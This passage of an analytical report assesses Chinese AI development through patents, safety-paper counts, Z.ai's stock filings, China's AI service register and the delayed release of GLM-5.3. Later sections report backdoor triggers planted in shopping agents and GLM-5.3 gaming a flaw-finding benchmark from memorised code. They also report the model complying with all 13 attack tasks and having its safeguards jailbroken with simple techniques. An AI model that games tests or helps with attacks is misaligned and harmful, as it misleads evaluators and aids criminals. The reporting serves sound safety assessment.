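Part of this reversal comes from comparing different periods. The grant figures cover 2024 alone, while the citation figures cover patents granted since 2010. The United States accounted for 43% of AI patent grants in 2015, and those older patents have had longer to attract citations.

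To measure the influence of a country's patents, the National Science Board calculates what share of them are among the most cited 1% of patents of the same age and technology. A score of 1 is average. The score for American AI patents fell from 2.74 in 2010 to 1.73 in 2021, which is still above average. China's score hardly changed, although its number of patents grew enormously.

Citations also reflect national rules and habits. American law requires applicants to disclose known relevant earlier work, which makes their citation lists long, and inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. This may be why two analyses disagree about who learns from whom. Stanford HAI finds that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones much less often. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, which summarizes a study by Fang and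 colleagues, reports that Chinese AI inventors cite American patents more intensively than Americans cite Chinese ones. The first analysis measures the flow of citations and the second measures how readily each side cites the other, so both could be right.

Patents granted abroad are another test of quality, because companies rarely pay for foreign protection unless they expect an invention to be worth the cost. Across all technologies, Chinese companies received 11% of US patents in 2025 and American companies almost half, according to IFI CLAIMS's *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights*. In biotechnology and medical technology, inventors in China accounted for 64% of the world's newly granted patent families in 2024 but only about 4.6% of US patents. Americans have a home advantage at the US office, so a European or Japanese count would be a fairer comparison of the two countries.

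### Delays and subsidies

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. If DeepSeek had applied for a patent when it released R1 in January 2025, outsiders might not have seen the application until July 2026, the month Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Applicants can request earlier publication in China, and those who file only in the United States can prevent publication until the patent is granted.

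Counts of granted patents lag even further behind. The US patent office takes an average of 26.5 months to decide on an application. Some offices are slow to share their data, and analysts often drop recent years because they are incomplete. Our World in Data (2026) updated its chart of AI patent applications in April 2026, but the series ends in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

Subsidies have inflated China's patent counts. For years, local governments set targets for patent applications and paid companies and universities to file them, sometimes more than the filing cost. In 2021 China's patent office ordered local governments to stop subsidising applications by that June and to phase out the remaining patent subsidies by 2025. Counts of older filings therefore partly reflect how much local governments paid.

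Fang and colleagues tested whether the patents in the boom were mostly worthless. They measured how much more a company's share price rose than the market on the day it received a patent. In both countries, investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents. Private Chinese firms were also slightly more likely to cite patents from universities and state-owned companies than those from other private firms, so those institutions' patents seem to contain something useful.

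The share-price test is good evidence against the claim that China's AI patents have no economic value. It is weaker evidence about subsidies, because it compares AI patents with other patents from the same country. If subsidies had produced weak filings in every field, AI patents could still be worth more than the rest.

### Concordia AI's database of safety papers

Counts of all AI research don't measure safety, so Concordia AI built a database of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI. The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* describes papers and preprints released between April 2023 and May 2024. The database includes only papers that have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and study either large models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia excluded many safety papers on smaller models to keep the boundary clear.

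It sorted the papers into four main areas:

- Alignment is work on making a model's tendencies and actions beneficial, including ways to make it forget dangerous knowledge.
- Robustness is work on how well models withstand attacks and other disturbances.
- Systemic safety covers wider dangers such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI in science, and deepfakes.
- Monitoring includes tests for dangerous abilities and interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

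Alignment was the most common subject, and there was little work on interpretability. The average number of papers rose from six a month in the first seven months to nearly 15 a month in the next six.

To find the leading institutions, Concordia looked at the last two or three authors of each paper, who usually direct the research. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among these last authors on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities such as Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan. Shanghai AI Laboratory and ByteDance's Responsible AI team also qualified.

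Even this careful list has borderline cases. It includes a team at Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. ByteDance is Chinese, but researchers based in the United States did its relevant work. A count by location would assign the Microsoft team to China and the ByteDance team to the United States.

The Emerging Technology Observatory defines safety research much more broadly than Concordia does. It counts 6,772 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, or about 1,100 a year, whereas Concordia's monthly averages add up to only about 130 papers in 13 months. The Observatory counts more American articles over the same six years, 11,829, but China's annual output grew faster, by 365% compared with 66%. Tsinghua had 145 highly cited safety articles, more than any other institution, compared with 126 at Carnegie Mellon.

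Some of this growth reflects the growth of the field. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, research on large language models grew by 886% worldwide over the same period. Concordia's rule could also raise the count, because a Chinese team that moved its safety experiments from small models to large ones would enter the database without doing any more safety research.

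### More safety papers, safer models?

A rising count shows that more Chinese researchers know how to study these dangers. The models people use will become safer only if their developers adopt the researchers' methods and those methods work.

There is little sign of the first step in Concordia's list. Of the six developers that outsiders assess most often, only ByteDance had a group among the 11. Alibaba has 125 articles in the Observatory's broader count, but DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are not among the ten leading companies. Developers can still learn from university research by reading the papers and hiring the authors.

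Many safety papers also describe problems without solving them. Researchers at Peking University and the messaging service WeChat, for example, showed how to plant hidden triggers that make AI shopping agents misbehave. This work is valuable because developers can't fix a weakness they don't know about. But a paper on a weakness that nobody has fixed adds as much to the count as a paper on a defence that every developer has adopted.

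Safety research has grown rapidly for years, but tests of the models don't show a matching improvement. CAICT still found weak safeguards in most of the Chinese coding models it tested, and Concordia's monitoring found progress on misuse but not on loss of control. To know whether research has made a product safer, an assessor has to test the product or find out which methods its developer used.

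### What technical reports add

Developers describe some of their methods in the technical reports that accompany new models. Such a report can explain how a leading model works, but it adds only one to a count of hundreds of thousands of papers.

DeepSeek's report on V3, for example, shows how the company dealt with American export controls. It trained the model on H800 chips, which had slower connections between them than the H100s sold elsewhere. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and arranged the training so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. The model also stores a compressed record of the text it has read, which saves memory. An analyst can learn from the report that the slower connections had not prevented efficient training, which a count of papers or patents would not show.

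Reports can also give early warning. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. Eleven months later, DeepSeek used this method to train R1. A specialist who read the paper could have seen that the company had a promising way to train reasoning models, but not how capable those models would become. Such papers are hard to find among the roughly 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counted worldwide in 2024.

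Developers choose what to disclose and often leave out the most important details, as they did for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI identified worldwide in 2025, 80 were released without training code. Chinese developers also rarely publish safety results.

### Procurement notices

Analysts also learn little from papers and patents about who uses AI and for what. To find out, they read procurement notices, in which government bodies and the armed forces invite bids or announce the winner. Analysts collect these notices from official websites, search them for AI-related terms, discard false matches, and record the buyer, supplier and purpose.

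*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at CSET, examines nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and systems for analysing intelligence and predicting when equipment would need repairs. From these contracts, the report estimates that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most suppliers were private technology companies, and only 8% were on American export control or sanctions lists.

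A signed contract is better evidence of intended use than a patent, which its owner may never use. But it doesn't show whether the system worked, and the most secret purchases are unlikely to appear in public notices. The spending estimate is therefore uncertain, and fewer notices could mean more secrecy rather than fewer purchases. The study also predates the current generation of language models, so it is evidence of how the military buys AI but not of which models it uses now.

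### Counts as predictors

None of the organisations that publish these counts tests whether the counts anticipated DeepSeek's R1 or any other leading Chinese model. A proper test would rank Chinese organisations by their papers and patents at the end of 2023, for instance, and check whether those at the top went on to build the best models. It would also have to check whether the counts were a better predictor than simpler indicators, such as the number of chips each organisation had.

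A rough comparison suggests that patent counts can be a misleading guide to which companies produce notable AI models. Tencent and Baidu are among the world's largest owners of generative AI patents, with 2,702 and 1,902 patent families by the end of 2025. Yet in Epoch AI's list of notable models for that year, as Stanford HAI presents it, Baidu has one model and Tencent is not among the 20 organisations shown. DeepSeek has four and Moonshot three, though neither is among the leading patent owners that the National Law Review names. The largest owner is the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which published nearly all of its almost 3,000 families in 2025. Alibaba fits better, with 11 notable models and many patents. The comparison covers only one year and includes patents from that same year, so it doesn't test whether patent counts predict later models.

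National counts of papers and patents are a somewhat better guide to capability. China's growing share of highly cited papers was a sign that it had the researchers to catch up, and its models have since come close to the frontier. But China passed the United States in AI patent grants around 2020 and still had not passed it in model capability six years later.

Papers are probably becoming less useful for this purpose. Companies produced 17 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2021 but six of the top 100 of 2024, while they built more than 90% of the notable models of 2025. A country's papers and patents can show whether it has enough skilled researchers to compete over the next several years. An analyst trying to judge which company will release the next dangerous or impressive model would do better to read companies' technical reports and track their access to chips.

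## Company and regulatory filings: Z.ai's stock market listing and China's register of AI services

Developers decide what to put in a technical report, but the law requires some disclosures. A company must publish its accounts and describe its risks if it wants to sell shares to the public, and it must report to the regulator, the CAC, if it wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China. The documents for investors are public but mostly about money, while the reports to the CAC cover the AI service itself, and almost nothing in them becomes public.

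### Z.ai's accounts

Z.ai, then officially called Knowledge Atlas Technology, listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 8 January 2026. It raised $552 million at a valuation of $6.6 billion, according to Stockopedia. It used special rules for technology companies because it could not meet the exchange's ordinary financial tests. The table gives its figures in millions of yuan.

| Period | Revenue | Net loss | Research spending | Computing fees within research |
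|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 144 | 84 | 15 |
| 2023 | 125 | 788 | 529 | 312 |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,958 | 2,195 | 1,553 |
| First half of 2025 | 191 | 2,358 | 1,595 | 1,145 |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 2,072 | 2,131 | Not given |

The figures up to mid-2025 come from Z.ai's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares. The 2026 figures come from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). For all of 2025, China Daily (2026) reported revenue of 724 million yuan and a net loss of 4.7 billion yuan, a loss nearly a billion yuan larger than analysts had expected.

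Z.ai's net loss can be a misleading measure of its spending. Before the listing, some investors had the right to sell their shares back to the company, and Z.ai had to record the growing value of that right as a cost. The right ended with the listing, so the net loss fell by 12% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Excluding this cost, as well as share-based pay and listing costs, the loss rose by 12%.

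In the first half of 2025, 85% of Z.ai's revenue came from customers who ran its models on their own machines. A year later, 87% came from cloud services. This matters for safety because Z.ai can filter the requests that reach its servers, but not those that customers send to their own copies.

The company had 883 permanent employees in June 2025, including 657 in research and development. A year later it had 981 permanent employees. Its main suppliers provide computing hardware and services. The five largest accounted for half of its purchases in the first half of 2025, and the largest for 13%. The prospectus's summary doesn't name these suppliers, so readers can't tell from it whose chips Z.ai was using.

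MiniMax listed in Hong Kong at about the same time and was also losing a lot of money. Stockopedia observes that both companies went public unusually early, after tensions between China and the United States had reduced venture capital funding. By June 2026 Z.ai was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, and MiniMax was considering a listing there too, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). Both had raised their API prices because demand was strong and computing capacity was limited.

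### An upper limit on computing power

Computing fees made up 72% of Z.ai's research spending in the first half of 2025. From these fees an analyst can estimate the most computation that Z.ai could have bought for training. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, 1,145 million yuan is about $159 million. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800 chip, which gives

$159 million ÷ $2 ≈ 80 million chip-hours.

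That would pay for about 18,000 H800s running continuously for six months. In DeepSeek's pre-training of V3, each chip-hour produced about 1.2 × 10^18 operations. If Z.ai had used its chips equally well, it could have performed

80 million × 1.2 × 10^18 ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.5, which Z.ai released in July 2025, took 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a twentieth of this limit. Z.ai was also developing models for images, video, coding and agents, and developers use much of their computing for experiments. It may also have paid more than $2 an hour. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Z.ai was hiding a much larger model.

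The limit could also be too low. It would double if Z.ai had paid $1 an hour, and it leaves out any chips the company owned or used for free. But it can still rule out extreme possibilities, such as a secret training run of 10^27 FLOP. With the same money and efficiency, Z.ai would have had to rent H800s for about 20 cents an hour to carry out a run of that size.

Z.ai's interim announcement for 2026 gives only total research spending, so an analyst has to look elsewhere in the accounts for computing costs. The company's unpaid computing bills rose from 727 million yuan in December 2025 to 1,427 million in June 2026. Its advance payments for computing and other items rose from 116 million to 1,244 million. Both increases suggest that Z.ai was committing to much more computing power.

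In July 2026 Z.ai sold new shares for 27.2 billion yuan, enough to fund over six years of research at its early 2026 rate of spending. Its past spending is therefore a poor guide to its future training runs, and a shortage of chips is more likely to limit it than a shortage of money.

#### Checking a claim about 100,000 chips

Z.ai also told investors that it runs its models for customers on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. If true, that is about six times the 16,000 Huawei chips in the leaked DeepSeek transcript. The accounts can't confirm the number, but they show that Z.ai doesn't own most of these chips and so must rent them. All its property and equipment, including assets from a company it bought for 360 million yuan, was worth 855 million yuan in June 2026. Even if all of that had been chips, it would come to 8,550 yuan (about $1,270) per chip, and AI chips of this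 kind cost many times as much.

The accounts also suggest that the cluster reached its full size only around the end of June 2026 or later. Z.ai's total cost of providing its services in the first half of 2026 was 702 million yuan. Spread over 100,000 chips for six months, that is only about 1.6 yuan, or 24 US cents, per chip-hour, even if none of the money went to staff or other costs. That timing fits Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, was the first model it had served at very large scale entirely on domestic chips.

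### What Z.ai told investors about safety

Z.ai wrote in its prospectus that badly handled AI could have catastrophic results, and it called safety its first priority. But its evidence for its "leading" safety performance was the hallucination rate of a small model, GLM-4-9B, which invented facts in 1.3% of cases on one test. A low hallucination rate makes a model more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the model would help someone attack a computer network.

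The prospectus also has a section on risk factors, which lists what could go wrong for shareholders. In it, Z.ai warned that others might misuse its technology and that its preventive measures might not always work. It described the consequences mainly as lawsuits, closer scrutiny by regulators, and damage to its reputation and sales. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from later complaints, so listing a risk is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is.

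The interim announcement of August 2026 contains much more about dangerous capabilities, although Z.ai presents them mostly as selling points. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, and said this was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In CAISI's tests in July, GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models at hacking. Z.ai didn't say in the announcement which model earned the score, so the two results are hard to compare.

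Z.ai also reported that since the launch of GLM-5.2, it and security teams had found 2,436 software vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Outsiders can check some of this because Z.ai keeps a public ledger of flaws that software makers have already fixed. For the others it publishes only a hash, a short code calculated from the description of the flaw. Once the flaw is fixed and Z.ai publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company has not changed the text.

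Other safety claims in the announcement are harder to check. Z.ai said that professional teams had independently assessed its model's high-risk abilities before it released the weights, but it did not name the teams or give their findings.

Perhaps the most important disclosure concerns automated AI research. Z.ai described a plan for "Fully Self Training", in which each generation of GLM builds the environments that train the next. An agent running on GLM-5.3 had already helped engineers write the software that serves GLM-5.3-Flash, and Z.ai said this had halved the development time for some components. It added that many engineers are still involved and that people will continue to judge the risks. Tests of a finished model would not have revealed how the company uses it internally. But Z.ai had a commercial reason to impress investors with this plan, and outsiders cannot measure how much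 of the work the model did.

### US sanctions

On 16 January 2025 the US Department of Commerce put Z.ai and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which bars companies from supplying them with American technology covered by export controls without a licence. Z.ai said in its prospectus that it had not relied on any such technology in the period covered by its accounts, and so expected no serious harm from the restriction. US rules also kept American investors out of the initial share sale, although they could buy the shares once trading had started.

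Z.ai also warned that the United States might restrict Chinese companies' access to cloud computing for AI training. This is weak evidence that some of the chips Z.ai rented were American, because such a restriction would matter less to a company that rented only Chinese chips. The United States introduced such a restriction in November 2026.

### What securities law leaves out

Hong Kong's disclosure rules exist to protect investors. A prospectus must give them enough information to judge the company and its shares, and a listed company must announce events that would significantly affect its share price. Neither duty requires a company to test its models for dangerous capabilities or publish the results. Z.ai would have to tell its shareholders if one of its models caused an expensive disaster, but it could withhold an internal test result showing that a model could help someone make a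 pathogen, unless the result would significantly affect its share price.

The information in these documents also varies in reliability. Auditors examined the accounts in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026), but the interim accounts are unaudited. Benchmark scores, chip counts and descriptions of safety work are not part of the accounts. The stock exchange takes no responsibility for any of this information. But false statements can have legal consequences, so a company has more reason to be accurate in a prospectus than in a blog post.

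Investors know much less about several of Z.ai's competitors. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have raised their money privately and appear to have published no comparable accounts, which is why the leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors attracted so much attention. ByteDance is also private. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed, but their accounts cover whole groups that earn most of their money from other businesses, so readers cannot learn from Alibaba's accounts what a particular Qwen model cost to train.

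Z.ai's prospectus appears to show how much one of these groups earned from large language models. In a ranking by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, an unnamed "Company B" earned about 300 million yuan from them in 2024, slightly less than Z.ai. According to the notes, Company B was founded in 1999 and is listed in Hong Kong and New York, which fits Alibaba.

### Who has to register an AI service

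China's register covers more AI developers than stock market filings do, because it includes unlisted companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that providers must register generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A public chatbot is the typical case. The register does not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, even if it is more capable than any model on the market.

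The process depends on whether the company offers its own model:

1. The provider of a new service tests it and writes a security self-assessment, which according to Lawfare runs to more than 100 pages.
2. It applies through the local office of the cyberspace authorities, which reviews the documents.
3. If the service passes, it completes a national filing and the CAC adds it to the public list.
4. A company whose application merely calls a model that is already on the list, for example through an API, registers the application with the local office instead.

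Registering is one of several filing duties. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of China's AI rules by the law firm Han Kun (2026), describes separate filings for algorithms that recommend content, required since March 2022, and for services that generate synthetic text, sound or images, required since January 2023. One company may have to make several filings for the same product.

Z.ai's prospectus can confuse foreign readers because it states that none of the company's main products had required regulatory approval, but also describes the duty to undergo a security assessment and make a filing. The two statements are compatible if Z.ai's lawyers distinguished a filing from an approval. The difference is small for a company that can't launch a public service without completing the filing.

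### How many services are on the list

At the end of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) listed 748 services, and local offices had registered another 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). More than half of the services and three quarters of the applications were added that year. The CAC announced another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert reports 72 more services and 49 more applications for March and April. If the CAC removed no entries, the totals at the end of April were 868 services and 530 applications.

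| Date | Services | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

The number of services grew by about 37 a month in 2025 and 30 a month in the first four months of 2026. The slowdown is modest, and four months that include the Lunar New Year holiday are too few to establish a trend.

The totals are of little use for tracking frontier AI. Outside assessments concentrate on about six developers, whereas the list has hundreds of services, and a customer-service chatbot counts as much as DeepSeek's main product. The total rises when more companies offer AI to the public and complete the procedure, whether or not the best models have improved.

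Even simple percentages can be hard to reproduce. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) gives the city more than 200 registered models, or 30% of the national total, and 147 applications. Those applications are 34% of the CAC's year-end figure. The combined share should be between 30% and 34%, but the city reports 35%. It probably compared its own numbers with earlier national totals, which would have been smaller.

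### One public line for each self-assessment

The public list gives little more than each service's name, company, location and filing date. If each of the 748 services on the list at the end of 2025 had a self-assessment of at least 100 pages, the authorities hold at least 74,800 pages that outsiders can't read. The table compares this material with Z.ai's financial filings.

| Subject | Z.ai's financial filings | Public register | Security self-assessment |
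|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the provider | Public | Public | Given to the regulator |
| Spending on computing | Public in part | Absent | Not its purpose |
| Training data | General description | Absent | Given to the regulator |
| Results of content tests | Absent | Absent | Given to the regulator |
| Results of tests for weapons or loss of control | Absent | Absent | No published requirement found |

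A business can use a register entry to check whether a service has official clearance and which company is responsible for it. The entry doesn't show how narrowly the service passed, which weaknesses the reviewers found or what the provider changed as a result, so the business can't use the register to compare how safe the services are.

The CAC has some good reasons for confidentiality. Publishing the test questions would spoil the tests, as it would with CAISI's PortBench. Descriptions of training data may contain trade secrets, and details of a filter would help people get around it. These reasons apply less to summary results. The CAC could publish the share of harmful requests that each service refused without revealing the questions. Providers would probably object to being ranked, but the figures would let outsiders compare the official results with their own tests of the same models.

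### Do the required tests cover frontier risks?

The tests for a filing mainly concern content and legality, and the national *anquan* standard puts political content first. The generative AI rules of 2023 make providers responsible for the content and accuracy of their services' output, for personal information, and for the legality of their training data. A service could meet all these requirements and still be able to plan an attack on a company's network.

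China has regulated AI one type of application at a time. Han Kun's overview starts with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and ends with AI services that imitate human companions in 2026. The rules for recommendation algorithms require an option to switch off personalisation and forbid unfair differences in price between customers. This approach works well for harms that come from a particular product, but poorly for hacking or biological knowledge, which are abilities of the underlying model and are present wherever it is used.

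China's standards committee TC260 has covered the dangers of weapons and loss of human control in its AI Safety Governance Framework since the first version, in September 2024. But the framework is not binding, and as of early December 2026 no published rule appears to require tests for these dangers as part of the filing. That could change quickly if TC260 turns version 3.0 into standards as quickly as it did parts of earlier versions.

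If the CAC began to require hacking and biology tests, outsiders would not necessarily learn more. The results would go into the same unpublished self-assessment, and the public list would still show a name, a company, a place and a date.

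## Checking a safety promise: voluntary commitments and the delayed release of GLM-5.3

Some Chinese developers have promised to manage the dangers that the filing rules leave out. These promises are voluntary, so outsiders have to check for themselves whether developers keep them. Z.ai made an unusually specific promise in August 2026, when it held back the weights of a new model, GLM-5.3, for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

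### Who promised what

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was the only Chinese company among them. MiniMax and another Chinese startup, 01.AI, joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework had to include thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

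Chinese companies made similar promises at home. In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to CAICT, released safety commitments from 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. In July 2025 companies repeated them through CnAISDA, the association that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes, and put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek did not take part in this second round and that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled their commitments. It described compliance elsewhere as "patchy".

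Two documents from 2026 come closer to what the Seoul commitments require. The first, a risk management framework for open-weight models by Z.ai and Concordia AI, would satisfy Z.ai's promise only if the company also committed to applying specific thresholds to its own models. Z.ai mentioned neither the framework nor any threshold in the model card, the description it published with GLM-5.3's weights. The second, DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026, is a company's own policy, but DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, and the policy is too new for anyone to have compared it with several releases. For MiniMax and 01.AI, the finding from 2025 still seems to hold.

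### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. Outside experts mark each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They use published material, test results and an optional company questionnaire.

In the December 2025 edition, Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, up from an F in July 2025, and Alibaba received a D-minus. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest grade, a C+, but two other American companies, Meta and xAI, received the same D as Z.ai and DeepSeek.

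One objection to the index is that it rewards publication over practice. A company that tests carefully but keeps its results private can get a lower grade than one that publishes an impressive policy and ignores it. A rise from F to D may therefore mean that a company has become safer or only that it has become more open. The experts can hardly avoid this, because they can't grade work they can't see. Openness also has some value, because outsiders can check a published promise. But the grades are a poor guide to whether safeguards work. Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5.3's hacking scores and gave a safety reason for delaying the weights. An assessor of transparency would welcome both disclosures, but they don't show how the model responds to a criminal's requests.

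### What Z.ai announced

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, which it made by training GLM-5.2 further without changing the base model, on 14 August 2026. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The table gives some of the scores from the card.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
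| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of the best American models at finding flaws but well behind them at turning flaws into attacks, though its ExploitBench score was more than twice GLM-5.2's. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights for about two weeks to run more security checks and strengthen the safeguards. At first, only selected partners and verified users would have access to the most sensitive hacking functions.

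eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of open weights before. Wagner knows the field well, but he is not entirely disinterested, because his employer has worked with Z.ai on risk management.

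Z.ai's promise contains four claims: that it delayed releasing the weights, tested the model, found problems and fixed them. The evidence for each claim is different.

### The delay and the tests

The delay is easy to confirm. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) records that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement.

The two-week delay applied only to the weights. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API or a coding subscription that cost as little as $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. During the delay, Z.ai could still screen requests and close suspicious accounts. It gave up that control when it released the weights, which it acknowledged in a post described in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

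The delay could also have given defenders time to repair their software, but two weeks is short for that. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a head start over attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, whereas Z.ai's restriction on the weights was temporary.

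Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. During those two weeks, customers could buy GLM-5.3 only from Z.ai, and a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also works as advertising. Outsiders can't tell how much these commercial benefits influenced the decision.

There is less evidence about the tests. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab as participants in trials of the model. These organisations could contradict a false account, so the trials probably took place. But the trials, which found the 2,436 software vulnerabilities that Z.ai advertised to investors, measured how well GLM models find flaws, not how easily a criminal could get the models to help.

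The trials that found the 2,436 vulnerabilities also came too early to be the safety evaluation that the delay was for, because Z.ai published the vulnerabilities on 14 August, the day the delay began. The same firms may have tested the safeguards later in the month, and they may be the unnamed assessors that Z.ai mentioned to investors.

The model card describes Z.ai's settings for 15 benchmarks, all of which measure capability, in some cases including the time limit and the version of the agent program. It gives no refusal rate or jailbreak test results. Outsiders have only Z.ai's word that it tested the safeguards during those two weeks.

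### The problem Z.ai found

Z.ai did disclose one problem, the unexpected growth in hacking ability, and several testers have since confirmed that this ability is high.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double that of the previous model, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That agrees with Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores, which imply a 2.2-fold increase.

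Epoch AI estimates a longer lag than CAISI does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, but places it six to seven months behind closed models. The two organisations combine different tests, as they do when they measure general capability.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring several steps that depended on one another. The model completed three of them at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine out of ten scenarios in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

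Irregular also found a reason to be careful with Z.ai's strongest score, which was for finding known flaws. It planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and reviewed how the model had succeeded. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that can reproduce the original code can compare it with the altered version instead of analysing the program.

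CyberGym also uses flaws in existing software, so memory of its training data may have raised GLM-5.3's score there. Z.ai removed the files' version history and blocked most websites during the test, but neither step removes what a model learned in training. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so it may have raised their scores as well. It is therefore unclear whether GLM-5.3 would keep its lead of less than one point in a test on unfamiliar code.

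Nobody outside Z.ai can check the words "faster than we expected" without the company's earlier forecasts. Z.ai can't have been completely surprised, since Axios reported that it had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's ability to exploit the flaws it found exceeded Z.ai's intentions. Z.ai also did not publish any weaknesses its partners found in the safeguards during the delay.

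### Did Z.ai fix it?

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these safeguards, only the training carries over to the downloaded weights, so it matters most for an open release.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work well in outside tests. Irregular tested the officially released version, which refused none of the 13 attack tasks. That is a small sample, and a model that refused a fifth of such tasks would still have about a 5.5% chance of refusing none of them (0.8^13), but a much higher refusal rate is unlikely. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards with simple techniques in most attempts, and in some of their tests every time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards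 on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that its own restrictions are necessary, so it has an interest in this result. But anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the tests on the same weights, and Irregular's finding supports the same conclusion.

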